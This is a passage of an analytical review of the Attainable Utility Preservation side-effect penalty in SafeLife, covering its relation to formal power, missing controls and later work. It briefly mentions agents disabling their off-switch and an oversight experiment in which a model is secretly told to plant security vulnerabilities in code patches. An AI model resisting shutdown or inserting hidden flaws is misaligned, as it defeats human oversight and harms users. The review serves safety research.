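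Another reviewer of Turner and colleagues' draft objected that the sweep can't separate the effects of a larger encoding and a badly learned Q-network, because the two change together. The penalty's size may also change. If each number in the encoding varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the randomly weighted sum of 16 numbers varies about 2.3 times as much as a single number, yet λ stays at 0.1. A cleaner test would rescale the rewards and train all the auxiliary networks until they predicted equally well. If larger encodings still did worse, the encoding itself would be the cause.

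Side effects also grew with the number of levels. In a draft, Turner and colleagues attributed this to PPO generalizing badly, but a reviewer doubted it because PPO without a penalty hardly got worse. The published results support the reviewer. PPO's reward was slightly higher with 32 levels than with eight, while AUP's fell from 30.9 to 25.5 with the default encoding. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues suggest instead that one number may be too little to describe many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn.

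The amount of training per level may also matter. Going from eight levels to 32 cuts the encoder's random frames from 12,500 per level to about 3,100, and the auxiliary training from 125,000 steps per level to about 31,000. The Q-network could therefore be less accurate with more levels even if one number were enough to describe them.

The row for unlimited levels is the best evidence on how AUP behaves in new levels, because the agent is scored on levels it never practiced on. With the default encoding, AUP had 22% fewer side effects than PPO and earned 19% less reward. With a 16-number encoding, the reduction in side effects was about the same, but AUP earned as much reward as PPO. Turner and colleagues single out this result as promising, but it is the best of four settings, picked after seeing the scores, and the gap in side effects is only about one point. For a new level, a reduction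 of about a fifth is a safer estimate than the half found when the agent was scored on the eight levels it had trained on.

### A random sum of pixels

The random-projection reward gives each pixel of the shrunken screen a random weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weighted brightness values. It needs no encoder, so the agent skips the 100,000 random steps and starts on the task after 1 million steps instead of 1.1 million.

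The reward is less arbitrary than its name suggests, because all the weights are positive and making any part of the screen brighter raises it. It should still contain much less information about the game than the encoder reward, which comes from training on real frames. Comparing the two could show how much that training contributes.

| Task | Reward | Side effects | Result in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
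| append-still-easy | Same as Naive, lower than AUP | Same as DQN | Better than PPO, worse than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | Same as PPO | Same as PPO | Similar reward to PPO, frequent side effects |
| append-still | Slightly lower than AUP | Slightly higher than AUP | Much lower reward than PPO |
| append-spawn | Same as AUP, but see below | 52% of PPO's, but see below | Failed to learn |

The published account of append-spawn contradicts itself. Turner and colleagues write that the random-projection agent did extremely poorly, but a few sentences later they write that it matched AUP on reward and avoided 48% of PPO's side effects. Turner repeats both statements in his 2022 thesis.

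The second statement is more likely correct. It gives a specific figure, and Turner and colleagues call the result surprising after the agent's middling performance elsewhere. They also repeat in their discussion that the agent worked well in append-spawn. The first statement matches the draft, where the agent failed to learn this task, so it may be left over from earlier results.

If the second statement is right, AUP doesn't need an encoder to do well in append-spawn. The encoder agent had 39% of PPO's side effects there, and the random-projection agent had 52%. This gap is small given how much the append-still-easy results differed between two sets of runs. But the encoder agent did better in append-still-easy and prune-still-easy. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' draft concluded from the comparison that the choice of auxiliary reward seems to matter.

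The two agents may also have had different penalty weights (λ). The settings table in the published appendix lists a range of 0.001 to 0.1 for λ, but has a separate entry of 0.001 for the random-projection agent. The description of training there mentions only λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. If the separate entry is correct, the random-projection agent's λ was one-hundredth of the encoder agent's by the end of training.

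A much smaller λ wouldn't necessarily make the penalty weaker, since it could be a sensible correction for the reward's larger scale. Suppose the shrunken screen has 1,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The weights average 0.5, so the reward can reach about 500, while the encoder's outputs probably span only a few units. The penalty does seem to have had some effect, since the agent cut side effects in append-spawn. But its strength relative to the encoder agent's penalty is unknown, so the encoder's better results could come from a better auxiliary reward or a better-chosen λ.

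### Does the penalty also help the agent learn?

The main evidence that the penalty acts as a shaping reward is how quickly the AUP agent learned append-still-easy. Designers usually shape behavior by rewarding the agent for progress, such as with a few points for each step toward a goal. The AUP penalty never adds reward, so it can only make some actions less attractive than others.

A penalty for disruptive actions could still help if careless actions also lose the agent points. A chain reaction that destroys green cells can spread to the gray cells on the blue squares, and the agent loses 3 points for each gray cell that dies. The penalty might steer the agent away from such losses before it learned about them from the task reward. But the penalty would have to help while it was still quite small, since λ had reached only about 0.037 when AUP caught up with PPO at step 2.5 million.

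The sweep gives little support to the idea that the penalty generally helps agents learn. AUP ended training with less reward than PPO in 14 of the 16 combinations of levels and encodings, and both exceptions had eight levels. The penalty might speed up early learning and then hinder later learning as λ rises, but the sweep covers only the end of training.

Turner later changed his mind about rewards. In a note now at the top of the post announcing the paper by Turner and colleagues, he calls it a misconception that rewards specify an agent's goals. He describes a reward as more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. On this view, the penalty works by weakening the habits that led to disruptive actions during training, and the trained agent need not have any goal of preserving its abilities. This makes it less surprising that a penalty could affect both safety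 and speed of learning, but it doesn't show that this penalty did.

### The missing controls

Turner and colleagues suggested in their draft that small penalties for movement might explain why AUP's episodes were shorter. Training an agent with a fixed penalty for every action except the no-op would be a simple test of this shaping hypothesis. The penalty would carry no information about auxiliary values. If this agent learned as fast as AUP, attainable utility would not explain AUP's speed, and if it also caused as little damage, attainable utility would not explain AUP's safety either.

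Another useful control is to use the primary reward as the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues tried this after a reviewer of their draft suggested it, but the published paper doesn't include the result. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO and had about as many side effects. The researchers explained that changes in the agent's ability to earn the task reward didn't correlate with damage. This is evidence that penalizing changes in just any value isn't enough, so the success of the encoder reward needs an explanation specific to that reward, or to rewards like it.

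A different reviewer noted that the paper has no baseline with truly random auxiliary rewards. A separate random number for every state would be impossible to learn in SafeLife, but the network with fixed random weights that Saxena and Crowley used would be a reasonable substitute. It gives similar screens similar rewards without being trained on the game. Running it on the four main tasks, with penalties scaled to the same size, would show whether training the encoder on game frames matters.

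The experiments also don't show whether the agent needs auxiliary Q-values. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post asked whether AUP or the encoder contributed more to the results, and suggested setting the discount factor for the auxiliary Q-values to 0. Turner replied that the penalty would then vanish. With a discount factor of 0, a Q-value equals the immediate reward, which here depends only on the current screen and so is the same for every action.

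The commenter then proposed comparing the encoder's outputs for the next screen:

$$\left|E(s'_a) - E(s'_{\varnothing})\right|$$

Here E is the encoder, s′ₐ is the next screen if the agent acts, and s′∅ is the next screen if it does nothing. The expression measures how much an action changes the encoder's description of the screen, but not how it changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. If it worked as well as AUP, the encoder's sensitivity to visible changes would be enough to explain the results, and the million steps of auxiliary training would be unnecessary.

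The commenter doubted it would work, because damage in SafeLife often takes many steps to develop. Another commenter suggested letting the board run for several steps of inaction in both cases before comparing the encodings, as the planning agents did in the gridworlds. The SafeLife program can simulate both futures, so this version could detect delayed damage without learning any Q-values.

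## Whether one random reward's value measures power

To explain AUP's results, Turner proposes that damaging the environment usually reduces the agent's power, and that losing power usually changes how well the agent could pursue any one goal. In his thesis, he calls the first claim a conjecture. The experiments recorded damage and task reward but not power, so the explanation depends on mathematics and indirect evidence, mainly how few auxiliary rewards the agents needed.

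### The formal definition

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues start with average optimal value, which is the agent's attainable utility in its current state averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They then make two adjustments. They subtract the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. They also rescale the result, because values can grow without limit as γ approaches 1. This gives

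$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(s)\big]\Big)$$

where V* is attainable utility for the reward function R and 𝔼 is the average over the reward functions in the distribution.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1:

- A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw.
- If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.
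- If the second state always sends the agent straight back, its power is about 0.58 at a γ of 0.97, because it can spend only every other step there.

Power depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only function in the distribution rewards the agent for being shut down, shutdown is the state with the most power. A single auxiliary reward is also a one-member distribution, so its attainable value always measures power in a trivial sense. It is more interesting to ask whether that value also tracks power over a wide range of goals.

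The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of power, based on the policies an agent actually knows. Their example has five possible final states, but the actions leading to two of them are hidden among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5, one that can find three of the final states has 0.75, and one that can find all five has about 0.83.

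This second version is closer to what happened in SafeLife, where the Q-network learned from a policy trained for a million steps. If a green pattern is useful only to a more skilled player, destroying it may not change the learned Q-values.

### Why the penalty is at least as large as the change in power

Turner treats the AUP penalty as a sample-based estimate of what he calls attainable utility distance. Write ΔV for the difference between an auxiliary reward's attainable value after an action and after a no-op. The distance is the average absolute value of ΔV over the whole distribution of reward functions. He proves that

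$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,|\Delta V_R|\,\big] \;\geq\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}_R[\Delta V_R]\,\big|$$

The right-hand side is the size of the change in average optimal value. If all states have the same average reward, this is the change in power multiplied by γ/(1−γ), or about 32 at a γ of 0.97. The inequality holds because gains and losses can cancel on the right but not on the left, as in this example with four goals:

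| Change in attainable value for each goal | Average absolute change | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | 3 | −3 |
| +3, +3, +3, +3 | 3 | +3 |
| +3, +3, −3, −3 | 3 | 0 |

A small expected penalty therefore guarantees a small change in average value, which is the more useful implication for safety. But a large penalty doesn't imply a large change in power. In the last row, the agent gets better at two of its four goals and worse at the other two, and the penalty is as large as if it had gotten worse at all four.

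In practice, the value of one random reward can easily change while a robot's power stays the same. Suppose a moving walkway is carrying a robot into a room with ten positions, and the robot can step off into another room with ten positions. Neither room has an exit. The robot has the same power in both, but for any particular random reward, the best position in one room will be better than the best in the other. If we ignore travel time, the gap averages about 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the robot would incur a penalty for changing rooms.

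*Attainable Utility Preservation* claims that the penalty depends primarily on changes in power and only secondarily on raising some attainable utilities and lowering others. Turner cites the inequality in support, but it gives only a minimum for the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of a typical penalty comes from changes in power.

The two quantities match when an action only removes options. If every final state the agent can reach after acting was also available after doing nothing, no goal can become easier, so there are no gains to cancel the losses. Without discounting, the expected penalty then equals the loss of power exactly. Turner also proves that this penalty grows as the agent loses more of its lasting options. Wedging the crate is close to this case, which is one reason the power explanation fits the gridworlds well.

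### How often a random reward misses a lost option

The inequality is about an average over many reward functions, and a single reward can differ greatly from that average. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent can reach ten final states equally easily, each with an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If an action removes one of the states, the agent's attainable value for a given reward function falls only if that state was the best of the ten, a 1 in 10 chance. The table gives the chance that attainable value doesn't fall for any of the auxiliary rewards. The figures are calculated from this example, not experimental results.

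| Random rewards | 1 of 10 states lost | 5 of 10 states lost | 1 of 1,000 states lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 4% | About 1 in a billion | 97% |

Even when the value for a single random reward falls after a loss of power, it falls by the wrong amount. Losing one of the ten states lowers the agent's power from 10/11 to 9/10, a fall of about 0.009. Nine times out of ten, the value for a single random reward doesn't change, and otherwise it falls by about 0.09 on average, ten times the fall in power. Changing rooms in the walkway example doesn't affect power, but its expected penalty would be nearly ten times as large as that for losing one of these states.

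The same problem applies to gains in power. In his AXRP interview, Turner imagined a person with a device that can teleport them to every place on Earth except one, and who could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade slightly increases the person's power, but it is useless for almost any destination they might want. A penalty based on one random destination would almost certainly miss the increase.

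Turner's thesis includes a general guarantee on the sampling error. If normalized values lie between 0 and 1 and the designer draws n reward functions independently, then

$$P\big(\text{error} \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where the error is the gap between the average penalty in the sample and the true average. For a 95% chance of an error below 0.1, this requires 185 reward functions. With one reward function, it guarantees nothing useful. The formula doesn't contain the number of states, so a larger environment doesn't need more rewards to reach the same absolute accuracy. But the guarantee assumes perfect Q-values, and an error of 0.1 would completely hide the 0.009 fall in power from losing one of ten states.

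### Correlated values or correlated rewards

Turner and colleagues hypothesize that one auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife because attainable values are correlated across reward functions. They suggest that destroying patterns lowers attainable value for a wide range of reward functions, and that whatever lowers it in general will often lower it for any particular one. They add that this correlation might explain why Tom Schaul and colleagues were able to train a single network in 2015 to estimate values for many different goals.

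In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner argues that if AUP merely preserved access to states, larger environments should need many more auxiliary rewards. AUP succeeded in SafeLife with only one, which he takes as strong evidence that it "isn't really about state reachability".

The sampling example shows a problem with the first step, because the number of rewards needed to detect a loss depends on the fraction of final states that the agent loses rather than their total number. If an action removes half of them, five random rewards have a 97% chance of including at least one that detects it, whether there are ten states or a billion. With independent rewards, the bigger obstacle in a large environment is that the average loss would be far too small to influence an agent, as in the enlarged crate example.

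One auxiliary reward with an independent value for each state would therefore be very unlikely to work in SafeLife. If it did work, that would be strong evidence against the reachability explanation. But Turner and colleagues replaced the independent values with a smooth function of the whole screen when they moved from the gridworlds to SafeLife.

A smooth reward can make access to states matter again. Suppose the encoder's outputs run from 0 to 1, and we group a billion boards into ten bands that each cover an equal range of outputs. If an action makes the top band unreachable, the best available reward falls from 1 to about 0.9, however many boards that band contains. Losing access to any other band leaves the best available reward unchanged, if we ignore travel time. One smooth reward can therefore measure access to one broad kind of board. This still measures reachability, but of kinds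 of states rather than individual states, so the SafeLife result doesn't rule it out.

Smoothness can also make attainable values correlated regardless of how the environment works. The random-projection reward is the clearest case, because it always favors brighter screens. If the pixels vary independently and by equal amounts, any two such rewards have a correlation of about 0.75 across screens. An action that prevents the agent from reaching bright screens would lower its attainable value for nearly all of these rewards, but mostly because of how the designers drew the weights. Two randomly drawn gridworld rewards have no correlation on average.

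The gridworld finding that about five rewards were enough is cleaner evidence for the hypothesis than the SafeLife result, because the gridworld rewards were independent and any correlation between their attainable values had to come from the level itself. But the levels were tiny, and a single push could close off most of the states. SafeLife is large enough to be a serious test, but its experiment didn't use independent rewards. Neither experiment shows that attainable values are correlated across unrelated goals in a large environment.

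Turner seems to accept that the kind of reward matters. He told AXRP that auxiliary goals should generally have the same format as the primary reward, which might describe the world in terms of objects. He also said that the SafeLife encoder captured meaningful regularities in what the agent saw, and that its reward wasn't uniformly random. The success of one encoder reward therefore doesn't show that any random goal would work.

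Two other SafeLife results count against the strong version of the hypothesis. With the task reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent caused about as much damage as PPO. If lowering attainable value in general usually lowered it for any given reward, the task reward should have worked too. Averaging over more rewards should also have given a better estimate of power, but the agent with four auxiliary rewards did much worse than the agent with one. This second result is weaker evidence because the extra rewards may have been rescaled copies of the first.

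### What reversibility guarantees

AUP has a further property that doesn't depend on any correlation. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can always get from state s to state s′ and back, with neither trip taking more than k steps, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1

$$|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')| \leq \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

To see why, suppose the agent is in s but would be better off in s′. At worst, it earns nothing during the k steps it takes to reach s′, and then it can do everything s′ allows. Its value in s is therefore at least γ^k times its value in s′. Since no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), the agent loses at most (1−γ^k)/(1−γ) by being in s instead of s′.

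| Steps needed to undo the change | Largest change at γ = 0.97 | Largest change at γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (3% of maximum) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 10 | 8.75 (26%) | 9.8 (4%) |
| 100 | 31.7 (95%) | 82.6 (33%) |
| Can't be undone | 33.3 | 250 |

At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the bound is strict for a single step but soon becomes loose. A change that takes 100 steps to undo can alter attainable value almost as much as a permanent one, even though an episode may last 1,000 steps. The two cases differ much more at the gridworld discount factor of 0.996.

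Turner and colleagues write that, in theory, AUP penalizes actions in proportion to how irreversible they are, but their proof gives only an upper limit on the penalty. An agent may do something permanent that barely affects an auxiliary value, such as kicking a credit card under a fridge. Some permanent changes can never matter much for any reward function. For example, if a robot can leave a building by either of two one-way doors that lead immediately to the same spot on the street, its choice of door can change an attainable value by at most 1, even though it can never go back.

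Power has a similar property. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can move between two states in one step each way, their power differs by at most 1−γ, or 0.03 in SafeLife. Small reversible moves therefore change power little and incur only a small AUP penalty. This similarity makes the penalty a reasonable candidate for measuring power, but it doesn't show that the penalty tracks power in other situations.

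### Effects 100 steps away

Discounting also limits how much delayed damage can affect the penalty. Suppose an action starts a chain reaction that, 100 steps later, permanently reduces the agent's auxiliary reward from 1 per step to 0. At a γ of 0.97, the loss in attainable value is

$$0.97^{100} \times \frac{1}{1-0.97} \approx 1.6$$

This loss is smaller than the maximum change from two steps that the agent can immediately undo. At SafeLife's final penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty for it would be about 0.16 points, compared with the 3 points the agent earns for filling a blue square. At a γ of 0.996, the same loss would be about 167. These figures assume perfect Q-values.

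The discount factor γ also determines what kind of power the penalty could measure. When γ is 0.97, rewards in the first 23 steps make up about half of the total weight, so power mostly reflects what the agent can do in the near future. Which of two states has more power can also depend on γ. In Turner's example, one state has more power when γ is close to 0 because it offers more choices for the next step, while another has more when γ is close to 1 because it offers more lasting options. An agent could therefore preserve its near-term power while losing abilities that would matter hundreds of steps later.

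### An experiment that would measure power

SafeLife's side-effect score measures changes to green patterns, which might or might not reduce an agent's power. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure damage, power and the attainable value of a single reward separately in the same environment. Turner and colleagues point to code that computes power in small deterministic environments, so measuring power would be straightforward there.

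The first stage could use a simplified SafeLife board with 12 squares, each alive or dead, and let the agent stand on any of them. This gives at most about 49,000 states, few enough to calculate attainable values for 1,000 random rewards. For every state and action, the researchers would record the damage, the change in average attainable value across all 1,000 rewards, and the change for one reward chosen at random. They would repeat this with independent rewards, random projections, encoder rewards and networks with fixed random weights. Changing the type of reward while keeping the board the same would show how much of the correlation comes from the environment.

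The levels should include cases where the agent causes damage without losing power, such as destroying one pattern and creating a different but equally useful one. They should also include cases where it gains power without causing damage, such as opening a door to an empty room. If the single reward's value changed when the agent replaced the pattern but not when it opened the door, the penalty would be detecting something other than power.

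A second stage would train agents with two different penalties:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta Q_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta Q_i\Big|$$

The SafeLife version of the AUP penalty averages the absolute value of ΔQ over the auxiliary rewards, where ΔQ is the difference between the auxiliary Q-values of the action and the no-op. An alternative penalty would average ΔQ before taking the absolute value. Gains and losses would then cancel, so with enough rewards it would penalize changes in power alone. The two penalties are identical when there is only one auxiliary reward, so the main SafeLife experiments couldn't have distinguished between them. The gridworld agents already learned Q-values for 30 random rewards, so testing the alternative there would require only a small change to the formula. If agents trained with it avoided side effects just as well, penalizing changes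 in power would be enough to explain the gridworld results. If they caused more damage, AUP's success would depend partly on penalizing changes that help some goals and hurt others.

Full SafeLife is too large for exact calculations, but researchers could estimate power by training Q-networks for 30 independently generated smooth rewards, which would take about 30 million steps. They could then compare the boards that PPO and AUP agents leave behind with the same boards after an equal period of inaction. If the power explanation is right, AUP agents should retain more power on average than PPO agents, and boards with more damage should show larger losses of power. The original auxiliary reward should also add little information about damage once researchers account for the change in power.

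## Later experiments and extensions, from SafeLife to language models

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the SafeLife result with one auxiliary reward. *Be Considerate* (2021), a paper on agents that consider other agents' interests, reports in its review of earlier work that the single-reward method worked well. The closest thing to a replication is a student project by Saxena and Crowley, whose agent also caused less damage with one auxiliary reward than without a penalty. However, they used a different kind of reward, a different task and a different learning algorithm.

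Partnership on AI's public *SafeLife* benchmark would be a good place for a proper replication. Agents see each training level only once, then play 100 fixed levels ten times each. The benchmark combines the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

Reward and side effects are proportions of the maximum, and length is the average number of steps. An agent that does nothing scores 0, a perfect one scores nearly 100, and people with some practice reach the low to mid 90s. Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized PPO agent for append-spawn would score about −15. If AUP changed its results by the percentages Turner and colleagues reported for append-spawn, the score would rise to about 29. With the much smaller improvement they found on unfamiliar levels in append-still-easy, it would reach only about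 −10. A replication on these levels should easily tell these two outcomes apart.

### Reusing a safe agent in other SafeLife tasks

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested whether what an agent learns about side effects in one SafeLife task carries over to another. They trained two agents. The safe agent ignores the task and learns only from SafeLife's step-by-step impact penalty, the signal that Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted from the task reward. The task agent learns with PPO, but its training also pulls it toward the safe agent's choices by minimizing

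$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\,D(\pi_{\text{task}},\pi_{\text{safe}})$$

Here L is the usual PPO loss, D measures how much the two agents' action probabilities differ, and β sets the weight on D. D is large if the task agent would destroy a cell 90% of the time and the safe agent only 10%, and close to zero if both would step left.

To test transfer, Miret and colleagues trained a safe agent on a still board, froze it, and used it to guide a task agent in a different task. For example, a safe agent from the still removal task guided an agent learning to build on a board with moving patterns. They evaluated the agents on 100 levels that weren't used in training.

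The reused safe agents generally worked about as well as those trained alongside the task agent. In the removal task with moving patterns, an agent with the ordinary impact penalty caused very few side effects but failed to solve the task, while all the SARL agents learned it. In the building task with moving patterns, the ordinary penalty worked about as well as the reused safe agents, and newly trained safe agents led to shorter episodes.

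These results probably overstate how well every method performs, because Miret and colleagues chose which version of each agent to keep by its performance on the same test levels. The transfer may also have a simple explanation. On a still board, an agent rewarded only for avoiding changes can do perfectly by standing still, and this habit would be equally safe in any other task. Replacing the safe agent with a fixed rule that always chooses the no-op would show whether the agent had learned anything more useful than standing still.

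SARL uses a single safety signal that measures changes to the board directly and is neither random nor an estimate of the agent's power. Miret and colleagues call their method complementary to AUP because a safe agent could learn from any measure of side effects.

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) examined how SafeLife measures side effects and how the size of those effects relates to other common measures of an agent. The study evaluated various PPO and DQN agents to look for general patterns, but it didn't test whether a random auxiliary reward can make them safer.

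In *How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022), the same researchers added a safety policy that takes over when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold. This gave existing agents better trade-offs between performance and safety. The confidence signal does not measure how much an action would change the agent's abilities.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 future-task method is much closer to AUP. As *Be Considerate* describes it, the agent earns an auxiliary reward based on its own ability to complete possible future tasks. With a discount factor of 1, this reward comes only at the end of an episode.

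Suppose the tea robot's owner might later ask for any of four things, two of which need the vase. If the robot could do all four perfectly, breaking the vase would halve its auxiliary reward. The robot therefore has a reason to take the detour, even though its current task doesn't include protecting the vase.

This simple version can also encourage interference. If one of the possible tasks requires the sushi on the conveyor belt, the agent has a reason to stop the hungry person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues developed a second version that compares what the agent can do with what it could have done if it had followed a baseline policy. The agent should then get no reward for saving sushi that would have been eaten under the baseline.

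The future-task reward is still based on the agent's own abilities, and its simple version resembles the formal definition of power more closely than the AUP penalty does because it averages over possible tasks. But it rewards ability instead of penalizing changes in it, so an agent could earn more auxiliary reward by gaining the ability to do more tasks, or by disabling its off-switch to keep doing them. The method also uses many possible tasks instead of one arbitrary function of the screen, so it doesn't test whether a single random reward is enough.

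### Random rewards and a trapped person

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) also used random rewards in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, a study inspired by a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. They wanted an agent to leave vats alone on its way to a goal unless someone was trapped inside. They used six small gridworlds and generated 30 random reward functions with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the 2019 AUP experiments.

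The agent learns a separate Q-value for each random reward, using

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big[Q_i(s,a),\; R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

where s′ is the next state. An estimate can rise but never fall. This is suitable when an action always has the same result, but if results depended on chance, the agent would remember the luckiest outcome.

The side-effect penalty averages the decreases in these Q-values relative to doing nothing and ignores increases. In Turner and colleagues' comparison, an agent with a decrease-only penalty disabled its off-switch. Tong and colleagues' agent might do the same, but none of their six levels has an off-switch.

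A second term estimates how an action affects another person by applying the agent's own Q-values to the person's position, as though the agent were standing there. An agent that enters a vat is trapped for the rest of the episode, so it can learn from experience that being in a vat is bad for most random goals.

A rough calculation shows why rescue takes priority. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, staying forever in one state with a random reward is worth about 50 on average, while being free to reach the best of 20 states is worth about 95. Freeing someone therefore adds about 45, whereas the agent would lose only about 2.4 by breaking a vase in the earlier 40-state example.

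The table gives results from four of the levels. The first figure in each cell is the share of vats left intact. Where someone was trapped, the second figure is the rescue rate.

| Level | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With rescue term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | 4% | 99.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Basic, person trapped | 1% / 99% | 99.7% / 0.3% | 0% / 100% | 0.2% / 99.8% |
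| C-shaped, nobody trapped | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Detour, person trapped | 97% / 3.5% | 100% / 0% | 56% / 100% | 52% / 99.7% |

In the basic level with a trapped person, the side-effect penalty alone stopped almost every rescue, which shows that protecting an agent's own abilities can conflict with a person's interests. With the rescue term added, the penalty made little difference in the levels with trapped people, and in the detour level slightly more vats survived without the penalty.

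The penalty was also less reliable than it appears in the example runs. Tong and colleagues show an agent avoiding the vats in the C-shaped level, but on average a third of the vats there were still broken at the end of training.

The study therefore supports using random rewards to detect side effects, at least in another set of small gridworlds. But it always used 30 random rewards, so it doesn't replicate the single-reward result. The side-effect penalty estimates losses in the agent's own abilities, while the rescue term uses the same estimates as a stand-in for someone else's.

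### An AUP term in a proof about correctable agents

AUP also appears in theoretical work on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: defer to people, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, avoid lasting impact and do the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the first four, the safety objectives, take priority over the task.

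Nayebi extends AUP to agents that don't know the exact state of the world. The low-impact objective measures how an action changes the expected values of several auxiliary functions:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|m_i^{\text{after}}-m_i^{\text{before}}\right|$$

Each of the k auxiliary functions gives every state a value between 0 and 1. For each function, m is the expected value under the agent's beliefs about the state, either before or after it acts. One function might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 80% to 50%, that function's expected value changes by 0.3. If there are three other functions and their expected values stay the same, the penalty is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

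These auxiliary functions aren't random, and there can be any number of them. They also aren't Q-values, so the penalty no longer estimates how well the agent could pursue other goals. A designer could build some notion of future ability into the functions, as the off-switch example does, but averaging them doesn't by itself measure power.

The proof requires a low-impact weight large enough that even the smallest weighted penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain from the task. If task utility runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.1, the low-impact weight must be more than 20 times the task weight. If the other safety objectives were equal, the agent would then prefer an action that achieved nothing to one that completed the task with a penalty of 0.1. The designer therefore has to choose auxiliary functions that useful work doesn't disturb.

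Nayebi proves that if a learned version of the objectives has small enough errors, the probability of failure in a one-step game is at most proportional to the error. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance in the model's internal representation, but the proofs don't show that this measure would be accurate. Nayebi does not report an experiment with AUP.

### Adjusting the penalty weight after each mistake

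The most direct attempt to bring the AUP formula to language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any source, such as several smaller language models reviewing a stronger model's work. The penalty adds up how differently these overseers score an action and a safe baseline action:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

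where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is the baseline. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the primary agent's own score for the action.

Suppose a coding agent offers three patches with U scores of 0.92, 0.50 and 0.25 and penalties of 1, 0.3 and 0. The last patch is the baseline. Increasing λ changes the choice as follows.

| λ | First patch | Second patch | Baseline patch | Choice |
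|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.25 | First |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.25 | First |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 | Second |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Baseline |

Instead of fixing λ in advance, Overman and Bayati adjust it while the system runs. They use conformal decision theory, a method for controlling the average rate of mistakes without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. The update is

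$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where ℓ is the loss, α is the target average loss and η is the step size. In the coding experiment, the loss is 1 for a harmful choice and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful choice and falls by 0.015 after a safe one. It takes 19 safe choices to cancel one harmful choice, which matches the target of one in 20.

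This works because a large enough λ always makes the system choose the baseline. Call that level λ̄. If the baseline is always harmless and every other action has a nonzero penalty, λ cannot keep rising much above λ̄, because the system then makes only safe choices. Overman and Bayati show that after t + 1 choices

$$\text{average loss}\leq\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ is 3 and λ starts at 0, a target of 5% with η at 0.3 gives a guaranteed limit of about 8.7% after 300 choices. The extra 3.7 points shrink as the number of choices grows.

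The guarantee is weak evidence that the overseers can recognize harm. Even random scores would satisfy it if every non-baseline action always scored differently from the baseline. If the overseers were useless, the system could still meet its target by choosing the baseline often enough, but it would do less useful work.

The update also requires someone to tell the controller after each choice whether harm occurred, which is information AUP is supposed to do without. Delayed reports and random errors don't prevent the average loss from approaching its target, but consistent errors can. If inspectors found only half of the harmful patches, holding the detected rate at 5% would leave the true rate at about 10%. In SafeLife, giving the agent this information about green cells during training would defeat the purpose of the test.

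### Testing the method on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of work. The patch with the least work was the baseline. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told the model to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch ten times, each time with four randomly chosen files for context.

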